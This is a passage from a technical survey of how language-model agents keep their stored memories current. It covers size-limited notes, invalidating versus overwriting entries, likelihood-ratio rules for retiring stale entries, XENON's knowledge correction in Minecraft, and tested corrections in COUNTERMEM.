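The procedure changes one student's data but not the extraction step, so SAMI could make the same mistake with the next student who mentions a birthplace. Besides helping to find the fault, the procedure's classification separates false entries, such as Seoul, from stale ones, such as Chicago for a student who has since moved to Seattle.

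### Notes with a size limit

An agent can also keep one short set of notes instead of separate entries, and rewrite it as it goes. Every rewrite then has to preserve the latest value of each fact. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured how much relying on such notes lowers accuracy on 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. In one condition the model read all the relevant conversations. In the other it read them one at a time, kept notes of at most 300 characters, and answered from the notes alone.

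| Model | Full conversations | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Patel attributes the loss to poor maintenance of the notes, since the same models did well when they could read everything. But many errors involved missing facts, not outdated ones. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel. The test included no questions about facts that had stayed the same, so it can't show whether the models had trouble with updates in particular or just forgot facts in general.

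On 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% with a history of about two conversations to 28% with about 48. Accuracy stayed at 28% when the notes were allowed to grow to around 7,150 characters. The extra conversations were distractions with no further changes to the facts in question, so the drop looks more like losing facts than failing to update them.

Patel's remedy is to train the model to keep current values. After reading a series of conversations, the model answers a question and receives the reward

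$$r = r_{\text{cur}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{stale}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cur}}$ is 1 if the answer gives the current value and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if it gives an old value and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The reported training used only the first term. The training method, GRPO, has the model try each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

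Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 2,000 artificial conversation histories. Its correct answers on the 78 real questions rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This result comes from a single training run, so it is only an early sign that the approach works. GPT-5.4 did far better without this training, although Patel graded it with a different method. A larger model seems to help, though it didn't close the gap.

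### Overwriting or invalidating

Invalidating entries takes more space than overwriting them. In the main *StaleBench* test of 468 facts, overwriting left about 470 entries when the matching was good, while invalidating kept all 995 statements. The difference grows each time a fact changes, so a store that tracks a daily price would soon consist almost entirely of old prices.

The matching rule affects how the two compare on accuracy. Murshed kept the rule fixed, changed only what happened to the old entry, and scored each version by how often the current value ranked first.

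| Matching rule | Overwrite | Invalidate |
|---|---|---|
| Names and aliases | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.859 | 0.821 |
| Similarity threshold, short names | 0.513 | 0.451 |

Keeping the old entries did not reduce accuracy when matching was good. When matching was poor, invalidating entries did slightly worse, because a wrong match marks a correct entry as outdated and the search then ranks it below the entry that wrongly replaced it.

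But a wrong match is easier to undo after invalidation, because the retired entry is still there to restore. Reglos is designed to avoid losing entries. When the model call that compares new facts with old ones fails, it saves all the new facts, so the failure can create duplicates but not erase anything.

Invalidation doesn't prevent mistakes caused by late reports, such as an old invoice that arrives after news of a move. When Murshed shuffled the order in which statements arrived, invalidating by exact name did just as badly as overwriting. The invalidating store still had the correct values, but identifying them required the statements' own dates.

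Audits often require old entries. An investigator who wants to know why the agent sent flowers to Leeds needs the address that the memory store held that day, and overwriting destroys it. But old entries are difficult to keep out of ordinary searches, as Graphiti's default search shows. A system can instead move them to audit records, an approach that *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) attributes to a system called TOKI.

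Adding an end date does not correct an entry that was never true. Suppose the user says on 2 June that Mina's house number was always 41 and that the agent had written 14 by mistake. If the store treats this as a change of address, it will record that she lived at number 14 until 2 June, and it will give that address whenever someone asks where she lived in the spring. The store should instead mark the entry as invalid for all dates.

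When a user wants information erased, the store needs a real delete operation, because an end date or a tombstone is not enough. Some systems make this hard. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 cases of forgetting and updating, and some couldn't run because Graphiti has no command to purge everything that matches a query.

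## Deciding from successes and failures when to retire an entry

The corrections in the previous section begin with a statement that something has changed. But a stored plan or answer can also stop working without any such statement, and then its results are the only evidence of the problem. One failure is weak evidence, since good entries sometimes fail too. A common solution is to count votes for and against each entry and delete it when the votes against equal the votes for.

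### Votes in ExpeL and ACE

In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent practises on training tasks and retries the ones it fails. A language model then compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, or reads several successes from different tasks, and revises a list of lessons. It can add, edit, upvote or downvote a lesson. A new lesson starts with a score of 2. An upvote or an edit adds 1, a downvote subtracts 1, and the software deletes the lesson when its score reaches 0.

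Zhao and colleagues added the scores because even a successful attempt can contain poor steps and lead to a bad lesson. The prompt also lets the model downvote duplicates, so a downvote doesn't always mean that a lesson is wrong.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, which gives each lesson an identifier and counts how often it helped and how often it did harm. The model doing the task identifies which lessons were useful or misleading. The only pruning the paper describes is the removal of duplicates. According to *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026), ACE's released code also flags a lesson once it has been marked harmful at least once and at least as often as it has been marked helpful.

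The counts can also influence the agent directly. The ACE prompt in *AgentStream* (2026) includes them beside each lesson, with an instruction to prefer lessons with many helpful marks and few harmful ones. A lesson with 90 helpful marks and 30 harmful ones looks good by that standard, even if all 30 harmful marks came from its last 40 uses.

### The cumulative-sum test

Zhou and colleagues analyse these vote counts as change detectors. They compare them with the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 and which has long served in industrial quality control. The test keeps a score that rises when an entry fails and falls when it succeeds, but never drops below zero:

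$$S_n = \max\{0,\; S_{n-1} + f(Y_n)\}$$

Here $Y_n$ is the outcome of the $n$th checked use, and $f$ gives the points for a failure or a success. The store retires the entry when the score reaches a threshold $h$. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of successes can't build up protection against later failures.

The test works well only if the points suit the change it has to detect. Let $q_0$ be the failure rate of a healthy entry and $q_1$ the failure rate once it is stale. The best points are the logarithms of the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely each outcome is for a stale entry and for a healthy one:

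$$f(\text{failure}) = \ln\frac{q_1}{q_0}, \qquad f(\text{success}) = \ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

### An entry that falls from 95% to 75%

Suppose a change in the facts lowers an entry's reliability from 0.95 to 0.75. Its failure rate rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

| | Equal votes | Likelihood-ratio weights |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a failure | +1 | ln(0.25/0.05) = +1.61 |
| Points for a success | −1 | ln(0.75/0.95) = −0.24 |
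| Average change per use while healthy | −0.90 | −0.14 |
| Average change per use once stale | −0.50 | +0.23 |

With equal votes, the score still tends to fall by 0.5 per use after the change, even though the entry now fails five times as often. Only an unusual run of failures can push the score up to the threshold. With likelihood-ratio weights, one failure offsets about seven successes, so the score tends to rise by about 0.23 per use and crosses a threshold of 7 after roughly 31 uses. At that threshold, a healthy entry lasts an average of at least $e^7$, or about 1,100, uses before the test retires it by mistake.

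Equal votes can still catch this change quickly if the threshold is low, but then the store also loses many good entries. The exact formula in the paper gives these averages for equal votes with a floor at zero:

| Threshold | Uses before a healthy entry is lost | Uses before the stale entry is retired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 420 | 20 |
| 3 | about 8,000 | 72 |
| 4 | about 153,000 | 232 |
| 5 | about 2.9 million | 716 |

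Each extra point on the threshold makes mistaken retirements about 19 times rarer but roughly triples the delay. Seven-to-one weights avoid most of that added delay. With them, detecting the change takes 41 uses when a healthy entry lasts about 160,000 uses before being mistakenly retired, and 54 when it lasts about 3 million.

Equal votes are best for a different change, in which the failure rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. Using them amounts to assuming that a stale entry is wrong as often as a healthy one was right. That assumption doesn't hold when a change affects only some of an entry's answers.

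### Credit from before the change

ExpeL's score rises with each success and falls with each failure, and it has no upper limit. An entry that works for a long time therefore builds up a high score, and must then fail many times before the store removes it. ACE's two counts have the same effect.

Suppose an entry has a score of 300 when a change raises its failure rate to 0.75. The score then falls by 0.5 per use on average, so removal takes about 600 uses. TEPA's long-run estimate of validity was similarly slow to reflect changes, so TEPA checks recent outcomes separately.

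If the stale entry still succeeds more often than it fails, its score keeps rising on average. The store may then never remove it. Zhou and colleagues give lower bounds on the chance of this:

$$P_{\text{ACE-style}} \geq 1 - 2q_1, \qquad P_{\text{ExpeL-style}} \geq 1 - \left(\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}\right)^2$$

The entry whose reliability falls to 0.75 has at least a 0.50 chance of never being removed under the ACE-style rule, and an 8/9 (about 0.89) chance under the ExpeL-style rule. Both figures assume that its reliability falls before it has earned any credit. In one of the experiments, an entry had passed 90 checks when its reliability fell to 0.73, and the chance that either rule would ever remove it was below one in $10^{39}$.

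If an entry's score fades between uses, a reliable entry can be retired just because it is rarely needed. With the published settings of one memory system, a perfectly reliable entry that serves 1% of queries would disappear after about four uses on average.

### The KQA-STREAM test

To compare the rules, Zhou and colleagues built KQA-STREAM, a test in which facts in a knowledge base change while an agent answers questions. A typical question is who lives in the state where a given university is located. The agent can find the answer in two to four steps, each requiring a model call. After it answers one such question correctly, the system can save the same sequence of steps as a table of answers for other universities. Later questions need only one model call, but the table becomes outdated when the facts change.

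Each run had 200,000 questions and 24 edits to the facts. The system checked a random 10% of the relevant answers against the correct ones.

This test uses simplified versions of ExpeL and ACE. In the original systems, a language model decides how to vote. Here, each checked success counts as one vote for the entry and each checked failure as one vote against it, an ACE flag removes the entry, and the entries are tables of answers instead of written lessons. The results therefore show how the counting rules behave, but the full systems might do better or worse.

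The fairest comparison applied all the rules to the same 156 entries, using the same checks. These entries had come to be trusted and later became stale.

| | ExpeL-style | ACE-style | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in use at the end | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| Average uses before removal, capped at 10,000 | 4,069 | 3,949 | 67 |
| Stale answers per entry | 1,359 | 1,346 | 38.5 |

The researchers had left out 65 other entries because at least one rule removed them before they became stale. With these included, the share still in use falls to 41% and 38% for the vote counters and rises to 3% for the likelihood-ratio rule, so the exclusion doesn't explain the gap.

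The researchers also ran complete systems, in which each rule managed its own entries. The certified system tests entries before using them and uses likelihood-ratio weights to decide when to retire them. None of the systems were notified of the edits. The table below shows stale answers per 10,000 questions.

| Model | ExpeL-style | ACE-style | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 967 | 946 | 72 |
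| Qwen3-4B | 795 | 783 | 85 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 657 | 650 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 298 | 294 | 42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 480 | 445 | 51 |

The vote counters gave 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers, but their overall accuracy was significantly lower on only one model, Qwen3-8B. There they scored about 61% and 62%, compared with 65% for a version of the certified system. The vote counters use new entries immediately, so they can answer more questions from memory with fewer model calls. This gain can hide the stale answers in an overall score.

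### How much the weights matter

The large gap in KQA-STREAM seems to come more from stored-up credit than from the seven-to-one weighting. Most of the edits made entries badly wrong, with average failure rates of 0.75 to 0.90 after the change, so even equal votes moved those entries toward retirement. Equal-vote counters with a floor at zero needed 3.7 to 6.1 times as many uses as the likelihood-ratio rule to detect a change, compared with about 60 times as many for counters without a floor in the matched comparison.

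The best weights also depend on the entry. On four of the five models, the best single weighting in the main test gave a failure less weight than a success. In 217 cases where an entry became only partly wrong, the best tested weighting counted one failure as five to seven successes, and weighting them equally took 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses. A fixed seven-to-one rule would therefore work poorly as a general setting. The likelihood-ratio method estimates weights for each entry.

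### When a stored answer is worth using

An entry can also be bad from the start, so before relying on it, the certified system tests whether using it is better than having the agent work out each answer, which the paper calls live reasoning.

Let $r$ be the entry's reliability, $a$ the accuracy of live reasoning, $m$ the number of model calls that live reasoning needs, and $L$ the cost of a wrong answer, measured in model calls. Using the entry costs $1 + L(1-r)$ on average, and live reasoning costs $m + L(1-a)$. The entry pays when

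$$r > r^* = a - \frac{m-1}{L}$$

If live reasoning is right 90% of the time and takes three calls, and a wrong answer is as bad as making 40 calls, $r^*$ is 0.9 − 2/40 = 0.85. An entry with a reliability of 0.95 is worth using, but not if its reliability falls to 0.75. If live reasoning were right only 40% of the time, the entry would still be worth using at 0.75.

### Testing an entry alongside live reasoning

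During the trial period, the agent answers questions by live reasoning while the system tries the stored entry on the same questions. For each checked question, it calculates how much using the entry would have gained or lost:

$$U = C_{\text{live}} - C_{\text{entry}} + L(Y_{\text{entry}} - Y_{\text{live}})$$

Here $C$ is the cost of an answer, and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the numbers above, $U$ is +2 if the entry and live reasoning are both right or both wrong, because the entry saves two calls. It is +42 if only the entry is right and −38 if only live reasoning is right.

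The system combines these results by placing imaginary bets on the entry. It starts with a balance of 1 and, after each check, multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda \frac{U}{B}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\lambda$ is the fraction it bets. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, one check in which only live reasoning is right halves the balance. A check with no difference in correctness raises it by about 2.6%, so the balance would pass 20 after 116 such checks in a row. The real system divides its balance among bets of seven different sizes.

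The entry counts as trusted when its balance reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of trusting an entry that is no better than live reasoning. For $\delta = 0.05$, the balance must reach 20. Bets on an entry that is no better than live reasoning don't increase the balance on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

A simpler method would estimate the accuracy of live reasoning, calculate $r^*$, and test the entry against that value, but an estimate from a small sample can be too low, which makes bad entries look good. In one calculation with a target risk of 5%, this method accepted an entry exactly at the break-even point 34% of the time when the estimate used 20 live runs, and still 8% of the time when it used 1,000.

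In the Qwen3-8B runs, one entry answered the questions about people living in a university's state. It was trusted after 33 checks, in which the stored answer was right every time and the answer it was compared with was right 26 times. The entry then gave nearly 3,000 correct answers. After an edit changed many locations, for example moving Cardiff University to Hong Kong, its reliability fell from 100% to 37%.

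For this entry, each failure added about 3 points to the score and each success subtracted 0.33. In the next four checks, the entry gave a wrong answer, a right one and two more wrong ones, which raised its score to 8.65, above the threshold of 7. The system removed the entry after it had given 29 stale answers. Under the ExpeL-style rule, the same entry had a score of 333 when the facts changed, and it needed about 1,250 more checks for that score to fall to zero. Only 346 checks remained in the run, so the entry stayed in memory and gave 2,427 stale answers.

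### Starting the test again after a change

Evidence from before a change can make a bad entry look trustworthy. In one simulation, entries were useful for 60 trials and then became no better than live reasoning. Of the entries not yet trusted when the change came, 11.1% became trusted afterwards, more than twice the 5% target.

Therefore, when the recommended system receives notice of a relevant change, it restarts the test and also discards and rebuilds any trusted entry the change affects. With complete notices, it gave no stale answers in KQA-STREAM. With half the notices missing, it gave 28 stale answers per 10,000 questions, compared with 325 for a system that relied only on notices. The likelihood-ratio rule caught most of the changes that had no notice.

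The tests also kept out bad entries. With complete notices, the recommended system trusted an average of fewer than one entry per run that fell below the break-even point, while the vote counters trusted between 111 and 595.

### Why rare entries may never earn trust

An entry needs enough checks to earn trust before its facts change again. Zhou and colleagues summarise the difficulty with a figure they call the certification load:

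$$\Theta = \frac{\nu \ln(1/\delta)}{p\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

In words, the load is the rate at which facts change, multiplied by the evidence needed for trust, divided by the share of uses checked and the evidence from each check. Here $\nu$ is the rate of change, $\delta$ the acceptable risk and $p$ the share of uses that the system checks. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how well one check distinguishes a good entry with reliability $r_1$ from a bad one with reliability $r_0$:

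$$\mathrm{KL} = r_1 \ln\frac{r_1}{r_0} + (1-r_1)\ln\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}$$

For reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, the KL divergence is about 0.051. With $\delta$ = 0.05, an entry needs about 59 checks, or 590 uses if the system checks one use in ten. If the facts behind each entry change once per 100,000 queries on average, $\Theta$ is about 0.0059.

An entry that receives a share $\pi$ of all queries can serve about $e^{-\Theta/\pi}$ of the queries it receives. In this example, an entry that receives 10% of all queries can serve 94% of its own, and one that receives 1% can serve 55%. An entry that receives 0.1% can serve only 0.3% of its own, because its facts usually change before it has passed enough checks.

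Adding up the queries that entries can't serve gives the total share that still needs live reasoning:

$$F(\Theta) = \sum_i \pi_i\left(1 - e^{-\Theta/\pi_i}\right)$$

Zhou and colleagues proved that, as the acceptable risk becomes very small, no method can reliably do better in the worst case, where good entries are barely good enough. In other cases, testing can be faster. In the experiments, a related test needed a median of 39 checks per trusted entry.

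Entries for rare types of question still had little chance of becoming trusted. One entry, for the 73rd most common type, had passed only 8 of the 39 checks it needed when an edit made it unreliable. Among the types ranked 101st to 300th, none of the 5,771 cases produced a trusted entry.

More checking only modestly reduces the share of queries that need live reasoning. In KQA-STREAM, the popularity of question types followed Zipf's law, in which the $i$th most common type has a share proportional to $1/i^s$. For small loads, the share of queries that need live reasoning is roughly proportional to $\Theta^{1-1/s}$. With $s = 1.2$, as in the experiments, checking twice as many uses reduces that share by about 11%.

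### Small changes and stored programs

The certified system's caution can reduce accuracy when few facts change. Zhou and colleagues tested four of the models on real changes in Wikidata from 1992 to 2016. In a typical year, only 3.3% of the answers to a given type of question changed.

| Method | Accuracy | Stale answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Live reasoning | 17.5% | 0 |
| ExpeL-style | 39.1% | 241 |
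| ACE-style | 39.1% | 238 |
| Certified, restarting tests after notices | 35.6% | 80.5 |
| Certified, also discarding entries after notices | 33.7% | 0 |

The vote counters were more accurate even though they gave more stale answers. An entry with a few outdated answers was still far better than these models' live reasoning, so discarding it lowered overall accuracy. Discarding such entries makes sense only if there is a reason to treat stale answers as worse than other mistakes.

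Certification did better on code. In a test of 521 programming tasks, the system saved working programs and reused them on new inputs while some task requirements and Python functions changed. The recommended system was right 84.9% of the time, compared with about 82% for the vote counters and 76.2% for live reasoning. The vote counters gave 35 to 73 times as many stale answers as a version of the certified system without notices.

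Many of the saved programs had never failed before a change, so even one failure was strong evidence that something was wrong. Among such programs that became stale and were later retired, the median delay was 30 uses, or about three checks, compared with 874 uses under the best fixed weighting. But the trial periods used many model calls, and the recommended system made 17% more calls than live reasoning alone.

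### Checks, labels and failure rates

These methods need a way to check whether an answer is right, such as a knowledge base or a set of software tests. The system must also choose which answers to check without knowing whether they are right. User complaints don't meet this condition, because people are more likely to report failures than successes.

The likelihood-ratio rule also needs estimates of how often an entry fails when healthy and when stale. The trial period supplies the first estimate, but the second depends on a change that hasn't happened yet. In the experiments, the system set the stale failure rate to the break-even rate or 15 percentage points above the entry's healthy rate, whichever was higher. If the likely range of changes is known, the safest choice is to base the second estimate on the smallest change in that range.

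Unreliable verifiers greatly reduced the benefit of certification. When the verifier gave the wrong verdict 20% of the time, the certified system's average accuracy across the five models fell from 43.6% to 28.6%, and entries needed 3.7 times as many checks before the system trusted them. Vote counters were less sensitive to wrong verdicts. On Qwen3-8B, the ExpeL-style counter's accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 57.5%, although it trusted more bad entries.

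ExpeL's written lessons are as hard to judge individually as the hospital agent's records were, because the full list is included in the prompt for every task. Under the ACE prompt in *AgentStream*, the model has to name the lessons that influenced it. The system can then attribute the result to particular lessons, but only if the model identifies them correctly.

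## How a Minecraft agent revises its knowledge by acting

When a task fails, any of the entries the agent used could be wrong. *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, XENON, that decides whether it chose the wrong action or had the wrong list of ingredients. It does this by applying a fixed rule to its counts of successes and failures, without asking a language model what went wrong.

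### What the agent has to learn

In the video game Minecraft, players make items from other items. For example, an iron sword is made from iron ingots and a stick. The ingots come from smelting iron ore in a furnace, and mining the ore requires a stone pickaxe. To obtain an item, XENON needs information about which other items are required and which of three actions (mine, craft or smelt) produces it.

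Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, helps with the planning, and a separate program, the controller, moves the character. After each step, the agent learns only whether the step succeeded. If it fails to get an iron ingot, it may have picked the wrong action or lacked an ingredient, or the controller may have got stuck in deep water.

XENON starts with 67 goal items, three plans written by people, and the model's guesses about everything else. It keeps these in a requirement graph, which links each item to the items it requires. The model named the right ingredients for only 23% of 75 items, and got both the ingredients and the quantities right for only 8%. It also named some items that don't exist in the game, and 23% of the items depended on one of these nonexistent items.

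### DECKARD: predictions that block their own correction

XENON starts from a model's guesses, an idea it takes from an earlier agent called DECKARD. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECKARD, for which OpenAI's Codex model predicted recipes for 391 items and got the ingredients right for 66%. DECKARD then alternates between a "Dream" phase, in which it picks an item that its predictions suggest is within reach, and a "Wake" phase, in which it tries to get that item. If it succeeds, it replaces the prediction with what actually happened.

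But DECKARD can have the same problem as the store that saved only successful bookings. If it gathers the wrong ingredients, it never obtains the item and so never observes the right recipe. After repeated failures, it explores more widely from the items it already has and may find the recipe by chance, but until then it keeps the wrong prediction.

### Asking the model to correct itself

An alternative is to show the model the failure and ask for a better answer. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the model had predicted that an iron nugget requires iron ore and a crafting table. The agent had both, along with two iron ingots, which are what nuggets are made from, but it still failed to get a nugget. When shown the failure and the recipes for three similar items, the model named the same two ingredients again. When asked why mining a nugget had failed, it said the agent had no iron ore,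 although the agent had two pieces, and then chose mining again.

Part of the problem may be that the prompt includes the failed action. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on tool calls that had just failed. Adding the failed call and its error message to the context raised the probability of repeating the call, among four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, regardless of the message that followed it.

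Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again produced the most exact repeats, since the model then received the same input that had led to the mistake. The effect was weaker in the larger models Gumaan tested from each family, but none of these was big.

Larger models also repeat errors, though less literally. In *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), eight models, including OpenAI's o3, wrote trick questions, criticised the ones that broke the rules, and tried again. About 85% of the failed retries had the same kind of fault as the original. The share of valid questions still rose from 23% to 44%, but it couldn't have fallen, because the retries replaced only invalid questions.

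Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked five models to revise answers without telling them whether the answers were right. The models' accuracy on a maths test hardly changed, and all five got worse at predicting film ratings, while people who revised their own answers improved on both tasks. The models worked under a harder condition than XENON, because a Minecraft agent can at least detect that it failed. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

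### Wrong action or wrong requirements

XENON doesn't need the model to learn from a failure, because it removes failed actions from the options the model can choose from. For each item $v$ and action $a$, it counts the successes $S(a,v)$ and the failures $F(a,v)$, and rules the action out when

$$F(a,v) \geq S(a,v) + x_0$$

The tolerance $x_0$ is 2 by default. It allows for a controller that sometimes fails at the right action, for example because it can't find ore nearby.

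Suppose the agent has never made an iron ingot. (In the experiments, the starting plans already cover this item.) It has iron ore, coal and a furnace, and the model predicts that crafting is the right action. Crafting fails twice, so XENON rules it out (2 ≥ 0 + 2). Mining also fails twice and is ruled out. The only action left is smelting, which works. From then on, XENON smelts ingots without querying the model, whose weights may well still produce the wrong prediction.

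Now suppose the recorded requirements leave out the furnace. Smelting also fails twice, and XENON has then ruled out all three actions. One of them must produce the ingot, so XENON treats the requirements as wrong and revises them. It also resets the counts for ingots to zero, since smelting may have failed only because the agent had no furnace.

The conclusion can be wrong if the controller fails twice at the right action. Past successes also delay removal, as with the vote counters in the previous section. If an action stops working after 20 successes, it has to fail 22 times before the agent removes it.

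### Borrowing requirements from similar items

When the agent obtains an item for the first time, it replaces the predicted requirements with observed ones. For crafting and smelting, these are the items that disappeared from its inventory. For mining, XENON records the best pickaxe the agent was carrying, which can overstate the requirement. An agent that first mines coal with an iron pickaxe would record the iron pickaxe as a requirement, although a wooden one is enough.

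If XENON has to revise the requirements for an item it has never obtained, it discards the old list and borrows the requirements of the three most similar items it has obtained. It compares the items' names by cosine similarity. In the paper's example, the similar items for the iron nugget are the iron ingot, iron pickaxe and iron shovel, which together require iron ore, coal, a furnace, sticks, iron ingots and a crafting table.

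The borrowed list has far more than a nugget needs, but it includes the ingot. Once the agent has everything on the list, it can craft a nugget, see which items were used up, and replace the list with the true recipe. If it still fails, the next revision increases the required quantities.

After revising an item's requirements more than three times, XENON flags the item as possibly invented. It then revises the requirements of every item that depends on the flagged one, so that the agent can try to get them some other way. The flagged item may instead be real but hard to obtain, so XENON changes that item's requirements to eight of every material the agent has ever used to make something.

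XENON therefore keeps records under exact item names and uses similarity only when it guesses. A failure with `iron_nugget` never counts against `iron_ingot`, even though the names are similar. A misleading match causes some failed attempts, but it doesn't overwrite an observed recipe that still works.

### How much XENON learned

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the 67 goals whose recorded requirements exactly matched the game's, quantities included. After 400 episodes in MineRL, where a trained neural network controls the character, XENON reached about 60%. In Mineflayer, where hand-written code controls the character more reliably, it reached about 90%. A version of DECKARD and an agent that prompted the model to correct itself both levelled off at around 40% in both environments.

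Invented items remained a problem. Of the 12 items that depended on one, XENON learned about a third, while the other agents learned none.

These agents also differed in how they chose what to try next, so the researchers ran a fairer test by swapping the correction methods inside XENON, in a text version of the game with a perfect controller. They also altered the game's rules by replacing some required items with others and changing which action produced an item.

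| Requirements corrected by | Actions corrected by | Original rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's rules | XENON's rules | 97% | 97% |
| XENON's rules | The model | 93% | 12% |
| The model | XENON's rules | 57% | 29% |
| Nothing | XENON's rules | 53% | 13% |
| Nothing | Nothing | 46% | 11% |

The model corrected actions nearly as well as the fixed rules in the ordinary game, where its general knowledge of Minecraft helps, but it failed when the right action contradicted that knowledge. Its corrections to requirements worked somewhat better than no correction, but much worse than borrowing requirements from similar items.

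When the rules for seven items changed halfway through a run, XENON also relearned all seven. But the researchers told the agents which items had changed, so the test measures how well XENON relearns a rule, not how quickly it would notice a change by itself.

The model is still useful for choosing among actions that XENON hasn't ruled out. In a test with up to 45 possible actions and the true requirements supplied, XENON reached every goal in about 50 steps. The model alone never reached one, even when prompted to correct itself. Choosing at random among the remaining actions worked when there were few of them but became slow and unreliable as the number grew.

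Prompted self-correction did much better in a cooking game, where the agent had to find the right tool and command for each step of a recipe. It succeeded in 75% of episodes, compared with 100% for XENON and 9% for DECKARD.

### From knowledge to finished items

Accurate requirements made a large difference when the agent had to obtain a given item in MineRL. XENON succeeded 54% of the time with the requirements it had learned and 79% with the true ones. Optimus-1, an earlier agent, received the true requirements and used GPT-4V, a much larger model than XENON's, but succeeded 43% of the time. It succeeded 34% of the time when Lee and colleagues ran it with XENON's model.

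One wrong entry could put an item permanently out of reach. XENON failed to make a ladder in all 31 attempts with the requirements it had learned, but succeeded 95% of the time with the true ones. It also obtained none of the items made with redstone, a mineral found deep underground, compared with 75% with the true requirements. The model's predictions for that group were entirely wrong, and the controller couldn't gather eight of everything to search for the missing ingredient. With the more capable controller in Mineflayer, XENON learned five of the six redstone recipes.

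The researchers had made ore easier to find in these planning tests. In the standard game, XENON obtained iron items only 24% of the time when given the true requirements, and a planner that always produced a correct plan succeeded 27% of the time. Most of the remaining failures came from the controller.

### Why Minecraft suits the method

XENON must rule out every action before it revises an item's requirements. For an item it has never obtained, a tolerance of 2 means this takes six failures with three actions and 90 with 45. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of actions from 3 to 45, learning took about 10,000 steps instead of about 1,400. They suggest revising the requirements after a fixed number of failures instead, even if the agent hasn't tried every action.

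The names are also stable. An iron ingot is always `iron_ingot`, whereas an agent that recorded one place as both `Lagos office` and `Nigeria branch` would split its counts between them. Success is easy to detect because the item appears in the inventory. A failed attempt uses up only game time, but an agent that pays invoices can't make six wrong payments to find out which of its records is mistaken.

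### EvoGraph-Mem: a model judges each lesson

Most text tasks have no short list of actions to rule out. Qian and Ren (2026), in *EvoGraph-Mem*, let a language model judge the lessons that the agent used. After each task, the model reads what the agent did and how the task ended, and chooses one of three operations for every retrieved lesson:

- **Keep** adds the task to the lesson's positive evidence.
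- **Archive** adds the task to its negative evidence and takes the lesson out of retrieval.
- **Revise** archives the old lesson and writes a corrected one, which inherits the old lesson's positive evidence.

The model can also add a new lesson. When the next task arrives, the system finds related past tasks and scores each active lesson by

$$r = s - \lambda c$$

where $s$ is the number of those tasks in its positive evidence, $c$ the number in its negative evidence, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty.

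Under the published rules, however, the penalty is always zero. A lesson gains negative evidence only when the model archives or revises it, and both operations remove it from retrieval, so active lessons never have any. A single unfavourable judgement therefore retires a lesson, with no equivalent of XENON's tolerance.

Qian and Ren tested the system on planning games (PDDL), questions that draw on several documents (HotpotQA) and fact-checking (FEVER). With GPT-4o mini, its average score was 47.5, compared with 43.2 for G-Memory, the system it extends, and 36.4 for no memory. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 42.7, 40.9 and 36.1. It used about 73% more tokens than an agent without memory, but only slightly more than G-Memory.

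Archiving lessons seems to matter more than revising them on some tasks. On the planning games, GPT-4o mini scored 26% when it could only add and keep lessons, 34% when it could also archive them, and 31% when it could revise them as well. On fact-checking, the corresponding scores were 63%, 66% and 68%. Revising may add little because it can leave a lesson almost unchanged. In the paper's example, a lesson to check claims against several authoritative sources became a lesson to do that "considering the context".

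### COUNTERMEM: only tested corrections

A model's revised lesson may sound better without working better, so *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) stores a correction only after running it. For example, a database query for people aged at least 18 might contain the condition `age > 18`, which leaves out those who are exactly 18. After the query fails, a model proposes up to four small edits. The system tries each one from a copy of the same starting state and saves an edit if it scores better than the original. In this example, the edit that changes the condition to `age >= 18` passes.

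The record contains the old and new versions, the test results, and a condition for reuse: the request must include the boundary value. On a later task, the model first drafts an answer without access to memory. The system then looks for records whose conditions the task meets, and a small trained network picks one or none. If the network picks a record, the model uses it to revise the draft.

Pu and colleagues added COUNTERMEM to two agents: ReAct, which alternates between acting and reading the result, and Reflexion, which writes reflections. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, COUNTERMEM raised scores on all 12 benchmarks, which included proofs, code repair and database queries, by an average of 12.6 points. They also tested which parts of the method mattered in four of the six subject areas. The table gives the change in points compared with the same agent without COUNTERMEM.

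| Version | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Store suggested edits without testing them | +5.2 | +2.1 |
| Test edits but store nothing | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Test edits and store the improvements | +18.5 | +8.2 |
| Use stored records on the wrong tasks | −1.1 | −0.9 |

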